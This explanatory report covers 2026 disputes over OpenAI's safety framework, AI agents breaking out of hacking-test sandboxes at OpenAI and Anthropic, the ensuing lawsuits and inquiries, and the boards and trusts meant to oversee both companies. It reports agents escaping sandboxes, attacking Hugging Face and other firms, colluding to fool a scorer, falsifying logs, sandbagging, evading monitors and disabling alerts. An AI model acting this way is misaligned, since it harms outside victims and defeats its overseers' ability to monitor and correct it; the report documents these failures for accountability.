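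The evidence about the model's autonomy was mixed. Irregular, an outside security lab, tested it on multi-stage attack scenarios, and it solved none. But US government testers saw it make progress on difficult hacking tasks over tens of hours, and OpenAI thought its own results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

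OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model and said that what it saw suggested a low propensity for misalignment. But this monitoring happened after the fact, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not prevent harm in the way an adequate safeguards report would require. If the Midas Project is right about what the framework required, OpenAI came close to admitting that it had not complied.

The plain reading is stronger, although OpenAI may be telling the truth about what it meant. But a company that finds an ambiguity in its own safety rules just before a launch can follow the stricter reading or amend the rules first. OpenAI instead explained its interpretation in a note in the document it published with the model. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* lists the case under "Evading the rules".

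### SB 53 and the second framework

Since 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to follow their published frameworks and forbidden them to mislead people about whether they comply. The dispute was therefore about a possible violation of law, not just a broken promise. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Nolan that a violation would be "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is", since a company can choose its own plan and change it when necessary.

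OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is much higher than SB 53's threshold for catastrophic harm, which is more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack that caused $5 billion in damage and no injuries would be catastrophic under the law but not severe under the Preparedness Framework.

Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. OpenAI told Nolan it was "confident in our compliance" with the law. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it has announced no action over GPT-5.3-Codex since.

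California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced the case, alleging that OpenAI had knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The head of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites laws on unfair competition and public nuisance but not SB 53, though a claim of unfair competition can rest on the violation of another law. Both the state's accusation and the Midas Project's concern models that OpenAI was using internally, before or apart from any sale to customers.

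Meanwhile, OpenAI had changed which document SB 53 applies to. On 28 May it published a separate policy for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its official framework under the law. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires.

The two documents describe the most dangerous hacking ability in almost identical words, but only the Preparedness Framework requires the halt when a model has that ability. The newer policy says instead that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risks are unacceptable. It omits the disputed requirement for misalignment safeguards. It brings back manipulation as a risk, although OpenAI calls its approach there "exploratory" and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand.

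A court might still consider the Preparedness Framework, because OpenAI says the two documents together describe its practices. A false statement about following it could also violate SB 53's ban on misleading claims. But if OpenAI broke the halt promise today, the state would have a harder case than if the promise were in the official framework. OpenAI had a sensible reason to write a separate document, since California and the European Union ask for things the Preparedness Framework does not cover, but doing so left its strongest promise outside the document it must legally follow.

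### The argument that a model had reached Critical

OpenAI disclosed in July that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model were behind the Hugging Face attack. Nolan (2026) reported on 25 July, in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, that several experts thought the attack met the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical. If they were right, OpenAI should have halted the models' development.

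A model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can find and build working "zero-day exploits", attacks on flaws unknown to the software's makers, for many well-defended systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Johnston thought that "a plain reading" put the models over the threshold, because they had worked independently for a weekend and chained several zero-day exploits together. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

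Johnston also saw room for doubt. The first test requires exploits "of all severity levels", and those used against Hugging Face may not have included the most serious kind, such as exploits that give an attacker deep control of a computer's operating system. The test also requires exploits in "many" hardened systems, and one successful break-in does not meet that requirement.

The second test does not mention severity, so it gives the critics a better argument. But its terms are also loose, and someone would have to decide whether Hugging Face was a hardened target, whether the strategy was novel, and whether an instruction to solve a hacking test counts as a high-level goal.

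OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review. On 7 August the company said it had rated its earlier models, including Sol, as High. It did not explain in that statement why the attack did not meet the Critical threshold, so outsiders could not check its reasoning against the framework.

The attack also reopened the February dispute. Models that attack another company over several days appear to have long-range autonomy, so even on OpenAI's own reading, misalignment safeguards should have applied to their large-scale use inside the company. "So where are the safeguards now," Johnston asked. OpenAI could reply that a test is not a "deployment", but that would be a weak defense because the rule was meant to stop a capable model from escaping the company's controls. This charge is more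 serious than the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, because nobody accused that model of attacking anyone.

### Why OpenAI held Astra back

Two weeks after Nolan's article, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that a different model, Astra, had reached the framework's Critical threshold. Astra was not involved in the attack. OpenAI's statements over the next month show a series of partial pauses.

| Date | What OpenAI announced or did |
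|---|---|
| 7 August | Says it cannot rule out Critical for Astra; pauses internal work with the model that does not meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | Reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for its latest models; keeps its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarts the large training run |
| 1 September | Rates Astra Critical and says its safeguards are sufficient for release |
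| 3 September | Releases the model as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI had two reasons for the delays. The first, given in its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), was that new test results and expert assessments suggested a large advance in hacking ability. The second was the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a two-week pause after the attack, which included some of Astra's training, gave the company time to secure its training systems. It also confirms that OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's release while it strengthened protections against both misuse and unauthorized actions by the model. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* gave only half of this explanation, the danger from hackers.

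The eventual Critical rating rested on much firmer evidence than the argument in July did. In tests directed by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and used them to run commands on the computer running it. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control. This is close to the kind of severe exploit Johnston had said might be missing from the Hugging Face case.

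It is less clear whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt. It never stopped all work on Astra. On 7 August it paused only the activities that did not meet its new controls, and smaller training runs continued under stricter conditions later that month. OpenAI can argue that it did not rate the model Critical until 1 September, after it had decided on the necessary safeguards and put them in place.

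Whether OpenAI complied depends on when the duty to halt began. With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had treated "cannot rule out" as enough to apply the High safeguards. Under the same approach, the Critical rules would have applied from 7 August, when the company was still working out its new security requirements. If the duty begins only with a formal rating, a company can postpone a halt by taking longer to decide. OpenAI was far from ignoring the policy, since it slowed down at considerable sacrifice while the rating was still uncertain. But it did not stop completely, as the words "halt further development" suggest it should have.

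OpenAI had expected to update the framework first, but it had not. On 18 August it still described the revision as future work. Two weeks later, in a single blog post, it set out the safeguards for a Critical model and announced that Astra had met them.

### The basis for release

OpenAI released Astra because it believed the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", the same phrase that the framework uses for High models. It did not claim that the model had become less dangerous. It pointed to several kinds of evidence:

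- Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.
- In a simulation based on the test behind the Hugging Face attack, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56 percent of the time when its usual safeguards were off. Astra never did.
- Only a small group of testers would get the most advanced hacking functions at first.
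- Automated monitors would check the model's reasoning and actions when it used tools, and could stop work that looked unauthorized.

The simulation is encouraging, but OpenAI wrote it after the attack and knew what to look for. Six days after the launch, the company added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

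When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. It was also better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that the monitors read. OpenAI saw this mainly when it told the model to try, and found that Astra broke security rules less often than Sol overall. But the company was releasing its most dangerous model so far with a safeguard that worked less well on it than on its predecessor.

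OpenAI also applied its February interpretation in the system card, where it wrote that the framework required safeguards for Astra's internal use because of the model's "cyber capabilities and ability to act autonomously". This is consistent with what OpenAI had told the Midas Project's critics, but it does not resolve the original question for any High model whose autonomy OpenAI cannot measure.

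Days after the launch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in an essay that the company's ability to rely on monitoring a model's reasoning was "progressively diminishing". Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki also wanted the companies' safety frameworks to become mandatory and to be enforced by outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies. For Astra, OpenAI had written the framework, rated the model, chosen the safeguards and decided they were enough.

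## AI agents that broke into outside systems during tests in 2026

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability when they attacked Hugging Face, and it had deliberately switched off some of their usual protections. Anthropic tests its models in much the same way. Between July and September 2026, it disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during four such tests.

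### Why developers switch protections off

In a common hacking test called "capture the flag", the developer hides secret text on a practice machine and tells the model to break in and find it. The models that customers use come with classifiers, separate programs that detect and block help with cyberattacks. Developers switch the classifiers off during tests for the same reason they test helpful-only models, to measure what a model could do for someone who got around its safeguards.

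With the classifiers off, safety depends on isolation and monitoring. The developer runs the model in a "sandbox", a closed computing environment that should have no route to outside systems, and watches for signs of trouble. Hacking tests put unusual strain on both protections because they reward a model for persisting and getting past obstacles. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that developers run these tests many thousands of times, so even rare misbehavior is likely to occur. In the company's first review, six of 141,006 runs had led to a break-in at a real organization, or about one in 23,500, so someone who watched 100 runs would almost certainly have seen no break-ins.

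The missing protections made a large difference. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that a model's tendency to attack off-limits systems during the same test can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. That is reassuring for customers, but it means OpenAI's sandbox had to contain a much more dangerous system than the one customers use.

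### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's test, ExploitGym, contains 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. In July, AI agents (copies of a model that work independently with software tools) got stuck on these 198 tasks. They exploited previously unknown flaws in software inside the test environment, reached the internet and looked for help outside it.

From 11 to 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran commands on 41 of its servers, gained the equivalent of administrator access to one group of machines, and downloaded four private collections of code. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this. In a summary of the outside investigation he took part in, Greenblatt (2026) attributes roughly 5 percent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol.

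| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorized message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym test; on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff discover that agents have taken administrator-level control of an internal service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
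| 8 July | Agents regain access to the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert warns OpenAI of suspicious activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility |

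Hugging Face noticed the attack first. The company said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had carried out the intrusion, but that it did not know whose system it was. It found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. OpenAI did not learn of its role until nine days after the break-in began and a week after it ended.

In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the activity "internally", which was only partly true. The alert on 19 July concerned a separate intrusion by agents into OpenAI's own systems. While investigating it, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them in response to the attack. OpenAI's monitoring led to the inquiry, but OpenAI needed Hugging Face's help to connect the agents to that attack.

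The earlier warnings are more damaging to OpenAI. On 5 July, staff knew that agents had taken control of an internal service, but OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and restarted the tests two days later. The leaders handling that alert did not know how significant the agents' message board was, although another team had seen an agent use it in May. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. It calculates that the current version of the monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI has admitted that it should have responded faster to the early signs.

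### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI initially said the models had attacked Hugging Face to obtain the test's solutions. Two METR staff members and Greenblatt of Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reached a different conclusion.

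They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours, the agents had discovered how to produce the secret text for any task without doing the work. But they believed the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained it, so they attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. OpenAI says its version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

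About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognized that it was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group cheat. A few refused, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical". The agents thought Hugging Face held useful information, and they might have attacked a hospital for the same reason. Nothing suggests that they wanted to harm the company.

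At least 20 percent of the agents in the investigators' sample showed clear interest in falsifying the record of their actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained some false entries. The falsifications were small tests, and the agents' reasoning suggested that they were trying to deceive the scorer and only rarely people. This is less serious than a plan to deceive OpenAI's staff, but people also rely on those records to find out what a model did.

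The investigation's evidence about the agents' motives comes largely from their written reasoning, which may be incomplete. OpenAI restricted the investigation mainly to activity between 7 and 13 July. It could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators said that, apart from the removals they noted, it took out nothing important to their conclusions. They did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned fixes. The report is strong evidence about the agents' behavior, but most of what is publicly known about how staff handled the warnings comes from OpenAI.

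### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began its review on 23 July and found three incidents by the next day. Anthropic found a fourth in August, in transcripts that its first search had missed.

Irregular, which had also tested OpenAI's models, built the environments for all four tests. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. But the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, so Claude didn't have to break out of the test environments to get online.

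| Model | What it did | Whether it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (January) | Broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task | Anthropic has published only a preliminary assessment |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target | No, although it recognized that the company was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database | No; it kept asserting that it was in a simulation |
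| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application | Yes, once it concluded that the target was real |

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", arguing that Claude had believed what it was told. In a more thorough assessment that September, Anthropic withdrew much of that defense. It said the models had shown "biased reasoning" by explaining away evidence that their targets were real, and "recklessness" by risking serious harm to complete a narrow task. It also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

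Anthropic tested its first explanation by rerunning the Mythos 5 incident from various points and changing the evidence given to the model. Making the environment look more real did not meaningfully change the model's actions, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed the incident's evidence, piece by piece, to copies of Mythos 5 that were not working on the task. These copies were much more likely to recognize that the system was real, which suggests that working towards the goal had distorted the model's judgment.

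The new assessment also reported that when Anthropic reran the incident involving its newest model, the internal one, the model usually continued the attack. Anthropic had emphasized in July that this model stopped by itself, but that may have been luck. Anthropic also disclosed that Opus 4.7 had deleted some of its victim's records, which the July post did not mention.

Anthropic found that Claude did not try to conceal evidence of its actions, that the agents did not coordinate, and that they pursued no goal beyond the assigned exercise. Their behavior was therefore less alarming than that of OpenAI's agents. But the finding about concealment covers only behavior during the incidents. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 afterwards, the model was more willing to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answer.

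On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's hacking tests. This case is harder to blame on a faulty setup because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic's September assessment did not cover the case, so its finding of no concealment does not apply here. The company planned to analyze this case too.

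### Failures of the models and failures of the companies

A model fails when it does something harmful that it had enough information to avoid. By that standard, OpenAI's agents clearly failed, since many recognized that they had no permission to attack Hugging Face. Opus 4.7 failed by attacking a company it knew was real without checking whether it had permission. Mythos 5's case is less clear because Anthropic had given it false information, though it had plenty of reason to doubt that information.

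The companies failed by allowing those mistakes to reach other people's computers. Anthropic did not check that its tests were offline, and after the tests had run, it reviewed only a sample of the transcripts from most of them. OpenAI's sandbox was harder to escape, because its models had to exploit unknown flaws to get out. However, OpenAI's lapse was more serious, because it restarted the tests without closer monitoring after it had seen agents get out in May and take over an internal service in June.

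OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded the main model for exploring systems it should have left alone, and that this behavior increased during one training run. The company still described the attack as a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". That is hard to reconcile with its own evidence that, for two months, agents had been looking for ways around their limits.

Anthropic could not find a single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. In an experiment, it trained a model on 80 flawed exercises that rewarded cheating, and the resulting model was willing to break out of simulated sandboxes and attack simulated outsiders. Anthropic had found problems in more than 10 percent of its real training exercises that spring. It removed these exercises until it had fixed them, but admits that other flawed exercises remained in training and may have contributed to the incidents.

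### Detection, disclosure and remedies

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who discovered the break-ins | Hugging Face detected the attack; OpenAI later identified its own agents | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Time from first break-in to the company's discovery | Nine days | About three months for the earliest of the first three; about seven months for the fourth |
| Time from discovery to public disclosure | One day | Six days for the first three |
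| Outside investigation | METR and Redwood Research; six days on site | METR; an initial eight weeks |

Anthropic took much longer than OpenAI to notice its incidents, and the two victims it could reach at first had not noticed either. It might never have looked if OpenAI had kept quiet. However, nobody at Anthropic is known to have seen warnings and let the tests continue, as staff at OpenAI did.

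OpenAI disclosed its role quickly but took five weeks to explain it fully. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, who wanted the company to share more so that others could "learn from it rather than blowing past it". When Hugging Face published a 23-page report on 29 July, OpenAI added seven bullet points to its announcement (Fortune, 2026).

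OpenAI's own 37-page report followed on 26 August. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) points out that the report left out the instructions OpenAI had given the agents. The instructions matter because clear limits might have changed the agents' behavior. Anthropic published the full Mythos 5 transcript with its September assessment, so outsiders can check its interpretation of the most worrying case. It also searched about 481 million transcripts and reported no other break-in as serious as the four it had disclosed.

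METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader than the one it had with OpenAI. METR can examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, but it excluded its own conduct from the investigation.

Both companies made substantial changes in response. OpenAI shut down the research model and now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and testing that involves tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It is also clarifying who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it, the change that most directly addresses the failure of 5 July.

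Anthropic paused its hacking tests and built a monitor that can block an escape attempt, end the task and alert a person. It now asks outside testers to confirm before every test that the sandbox is sealed, check that the tasks are solvable, tell the model which targets are off limits, and watch the test as it runs. Most of these precautions are basic, and both companies could have taken many of them before July. The models' behavior is still a problem for Anthropic. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a seriously harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time.

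### California's lawsuit and the federal inquiry

State officials began pressing OpenAI within weeks of the attack. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) announced a joint demand by 15 states on 3 August, and the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena three weeks later.

California went furthest, suing OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and for creating a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the public. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI promised strict controls and constant oversight, then broke its own internal policies. According to the complaint, the company "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other organizations' resources.

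The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of every incident. The state also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

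OpenAI's own reports support the allegation about missed signs, but the state would need other evidence that the company knowingly endangered or misled anyone. The figure of 80 is hard to interpret without a definition of "loss of control", which could mean anything from a brief, harmless connection to the internet to another attack on a company. OpenAI said in July that it had found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face attack, but its review was still under way.

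OpenAI says that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that "every major AI lab" has identified. Anthropic's incidents support that, and Google and Meta have confirmed break-ins by their own models. But a shared problem does not excuse a company that told the public it had the problem under control. OpenAI also points to its published reports, stronger safeguards and continuing cooperation with the attorney general. These address the request for changes better than they address the state's claims about what happened before July.

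Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026) and Boone report that California wants a court to order those changes, make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged practices, and impose penalties of up to $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the complaint, the penalties would total no more than $400,000. The court could count violations differently, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than a fine.

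The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, is investigating both companies. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed them over possible violations, and CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the agency was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could be costly and force it to change how it designs its models. The FTC is not known to have accused either company of breaking the law.

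## Boards, trusts and investors

California's November lawsuit is against OpenAI Group PBC, which builds the models, and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it. At Anthropic, a trust can choose most of the directors. Both companies intended the nonprofit and the trust to protect the mission when it conflicts with profit. OpenAI's nonprofit board has openly acted against management only once, unsuccessfully, in November 2023.

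### OpenAI's chain of control

For years OpenAI's nonprofit ran the business through a for-profit arm. In October 2025 the company converted that arm into a public benefit corporation, which the nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, still controls (Fortune, 2025). The Foundation appoints and removes the corporation's directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. Only the Foundation's own board appoints the Foundation's directors. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, can go to court if the nonprofit strays from its charitable purpose.

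Both attorneys general let the conversion go ahead after securing conditions:

- On safety and security, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission and not stockholders' financial interests, according to the agreement with the California Attorney General (2025).
- The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit's board, can stop the release of a new product, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported.
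- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the corporation's board. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists this condition.
- OpenAI must give Delaware advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

Not For Private Gain, the coalition that had opposed the restructuring, called the first condition "a critical foundational requirement". If the committee thought a model was too dangerous to release and a delay would cost $5 billion in sales, the condition would bar the directors from considering the lost sales. But they could still tell themselves that releasing the model would serve the mission by beating a careless rival.

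The condition about separate directors is weaker. On a nonprofit board of eight, six people could still be supervising decisions they had made as directors of the corporation. Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, told the Inquirer that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. He has a point about its record on products, but the nonprofit's board once tried to replace the chief executive.

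### November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors voted to remove Altman. They said he had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (Field, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*). Ilya Sutskever, one of the four, had been weighing concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

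The fullest sworn accounts come from *Musk v. Altman*, which went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI business, accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported that the judge told Musk's lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." Safety came up mostly as evidence of whether people could trust Altman.

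Former directors said Altman had not told them about the decision to launch ChatGPT. In Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), Shivon Zilis recalls that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis works for one of Elon Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she is hardly a neutral witness. But *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* also describes the board's complaint about the launch, and reports that a version of GPT-4 went live in India before review by OpenAI's deployment safety board, an internal group that checks models before release.

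Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, said Altman told her that OpenAI's lawyers had decided a new model did not need to go before the safety board. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that she answered "no" when asked whether she understood that to be true. Musk's lawyer also alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review.

Tasha McCauley, another of the directors who voted to remove Altman, said she had thought the nonprofit could resist pressure from investors, but that it depended on management to keep it informed. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, in testimony reported by The Mendocino Voice (2026). Directors are usually part-time and learn about a company's products mainly from the executives they supervise. If a chief executive says the lawyers have cleared a model, directors have little reason to ask for its test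 results.

Murati's testimony is especially useful because she had wanted Altman to stay, although she now runs a competing startup. It is limited as evidence about safety because, according to AIChief, she called her criticism of him "completely management related". In the reported testimony, she did not identify a dangerous model that the directors were trying to stop when they removed him.

### Why the board lost

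More than 750 employees, nearly the whole company, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, which gave it influence even though it had no vote on the board. The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but if they insisted on it, OpenAI might soon lose almost all its staff.

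The board had given employees little reason to take its side. Murati pressed the directors for a fuller justification and feared that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". McCauley testified that the board heard reports of Altman and Greg Brockman calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Many employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been planning a sale that would let them cash in some of their equity.

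Even some people who worried about safety wanted Altman back. Rosie Campbell, who later worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, had doubts about him but testified that she signed the letter because she expected her colleagues to end up at Microsoft otherwise, and thought Microsoft would care even less about safety. The directors had no credible plan for keeping the staff and the mission together without him.

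Altman returned within five days. Of the four directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat. Campbell worried that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. The Superalignment team's chip shortage worsened after the crisis, according to several people familiar with its work.

The law firm WilmerHale then investigated Altman's removal for OpenAI's new board. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The firm attributed the removal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders cannot see how the firm weighed the evidence about skipped or disputed safety reviews.

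The summary and the testimony may both be right. The directors could have had no objection to any particular product and still have been unable to oversee safety, because they did not trust what they were told. WilmerHale's distinction between trust and safety makes less sense for a board whose main power over safety depended on honest information from the chief executive.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a nonprofit board should not accept a chief executive skipping a safety review and lying about it, even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's lawyers paid him $1,500 an hour, and he assumed their version of events was true. No court has settled whether it was. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). OpenAI maintained throughout that Musk was mainly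 trying to damage a competitor.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic announced its Trust in September 2023, two months before OpenAI's crisis. The Trust is designed to have five members with no financial stake in the company, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. It holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. Other stockholders elect the rest, and the founders control 50.1 percent of that vote.

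The Trust was supposed to gain its seats in stages. *Time* reported in May 2024, citing Anthropic's general counsel and incorporation papers, that the Trust would appoint three of five directors by that November. By then it had appointed one, Jay Kreps of the software company Confluent. In spring 2026, about a year and a half late, Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees had become a majority when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis, joined the board.

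The Trust's appointees soon lost their majority, because Kreps resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), found his seat still empty on 7 October, which left the appointees with three of the six filled seats. Under Anthropic's incorporation papers the chief executive normally breaks a tie, so Dario Amodei would have decided if all three appointees had voted to hold back a model and the other three directors had voted to release it.

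During those five months, Anthropic raised its threshold for AI research, disclosed four break-ins by its models and prepared to sell shares to the public. The Trust's members may be partly responsible for the vacancy, since they had the power to fill it. There is no sign that a tied vote occurred. But Anthropic had presented a Trust-appointed majority as its main protection against commercial pressure, and the board lacked that majority for most of 2026.

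The Trust's legal power is also limited. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic's founders and employees can overrule it together. OpenAI's chief executive and staff defeated the board in 2023 by threatening to leave, and Anthropic's founders and staff have a formal way to do something similar. This might make a dispute less chaotic, and the founders would need to persuade their employees. But the Trust would be weakest when nearly everyone at the company supports the chief executive, as happened at OpenAI.

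Outsiders cannot fully judge how easy it would be to overrule the Trust. As of early October, Anthropic had published neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement that might limit how the Trust chooses directors. According to the post on LessWrong, the public needs both documents to know who controls the company.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who can dismiss the chief executive? | The corporation's directors | The company's directors |
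| Who can remove those directors? | The OpenAI Foundation | The Trust, for a majority of seats; stockholders, for the rest |
| Who chooses the overseers? | The Foundation's own board | The Trust's own members |
| Who can overrule the overseers? | A court, if an attorney general sues | The founders and employees together |

The Trust has mostly appointed experienced executives. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, make up the board's safety and risk committee. Narasimhan's experience with drug regulation is relevant because drugmakers also have to decide whether evidence of safety is good enough. But neither man is an AI researcher, and Mowshowitz describes the Trust as a body for good governance more than for AI safety. Like OpenAI's old board, the two men will depend heavily on what the company's staff tell them.

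The Trust's control of the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, so it does not need an independent committee to nominate directors. It has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on its nominating committee. Once most of the founders have left and their special voting stock is gone, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which will make it harder for investors to replace the whole board quickly.

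### What directors may do, and what they have done

Anthropic's directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, if they are well informed and have no personal conflict of interest, a court will uphold the balance they choose unless no reasonable person would have approved it. They therefore have about as much legal freedom to release a risky model as to delay it.

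Only stockholders can sue over how the directors strike this balance. At a listed company, they need to hold at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Someone injured by a model might be able to sue for the injury, but could not sue to make the board give more weight to public safety.

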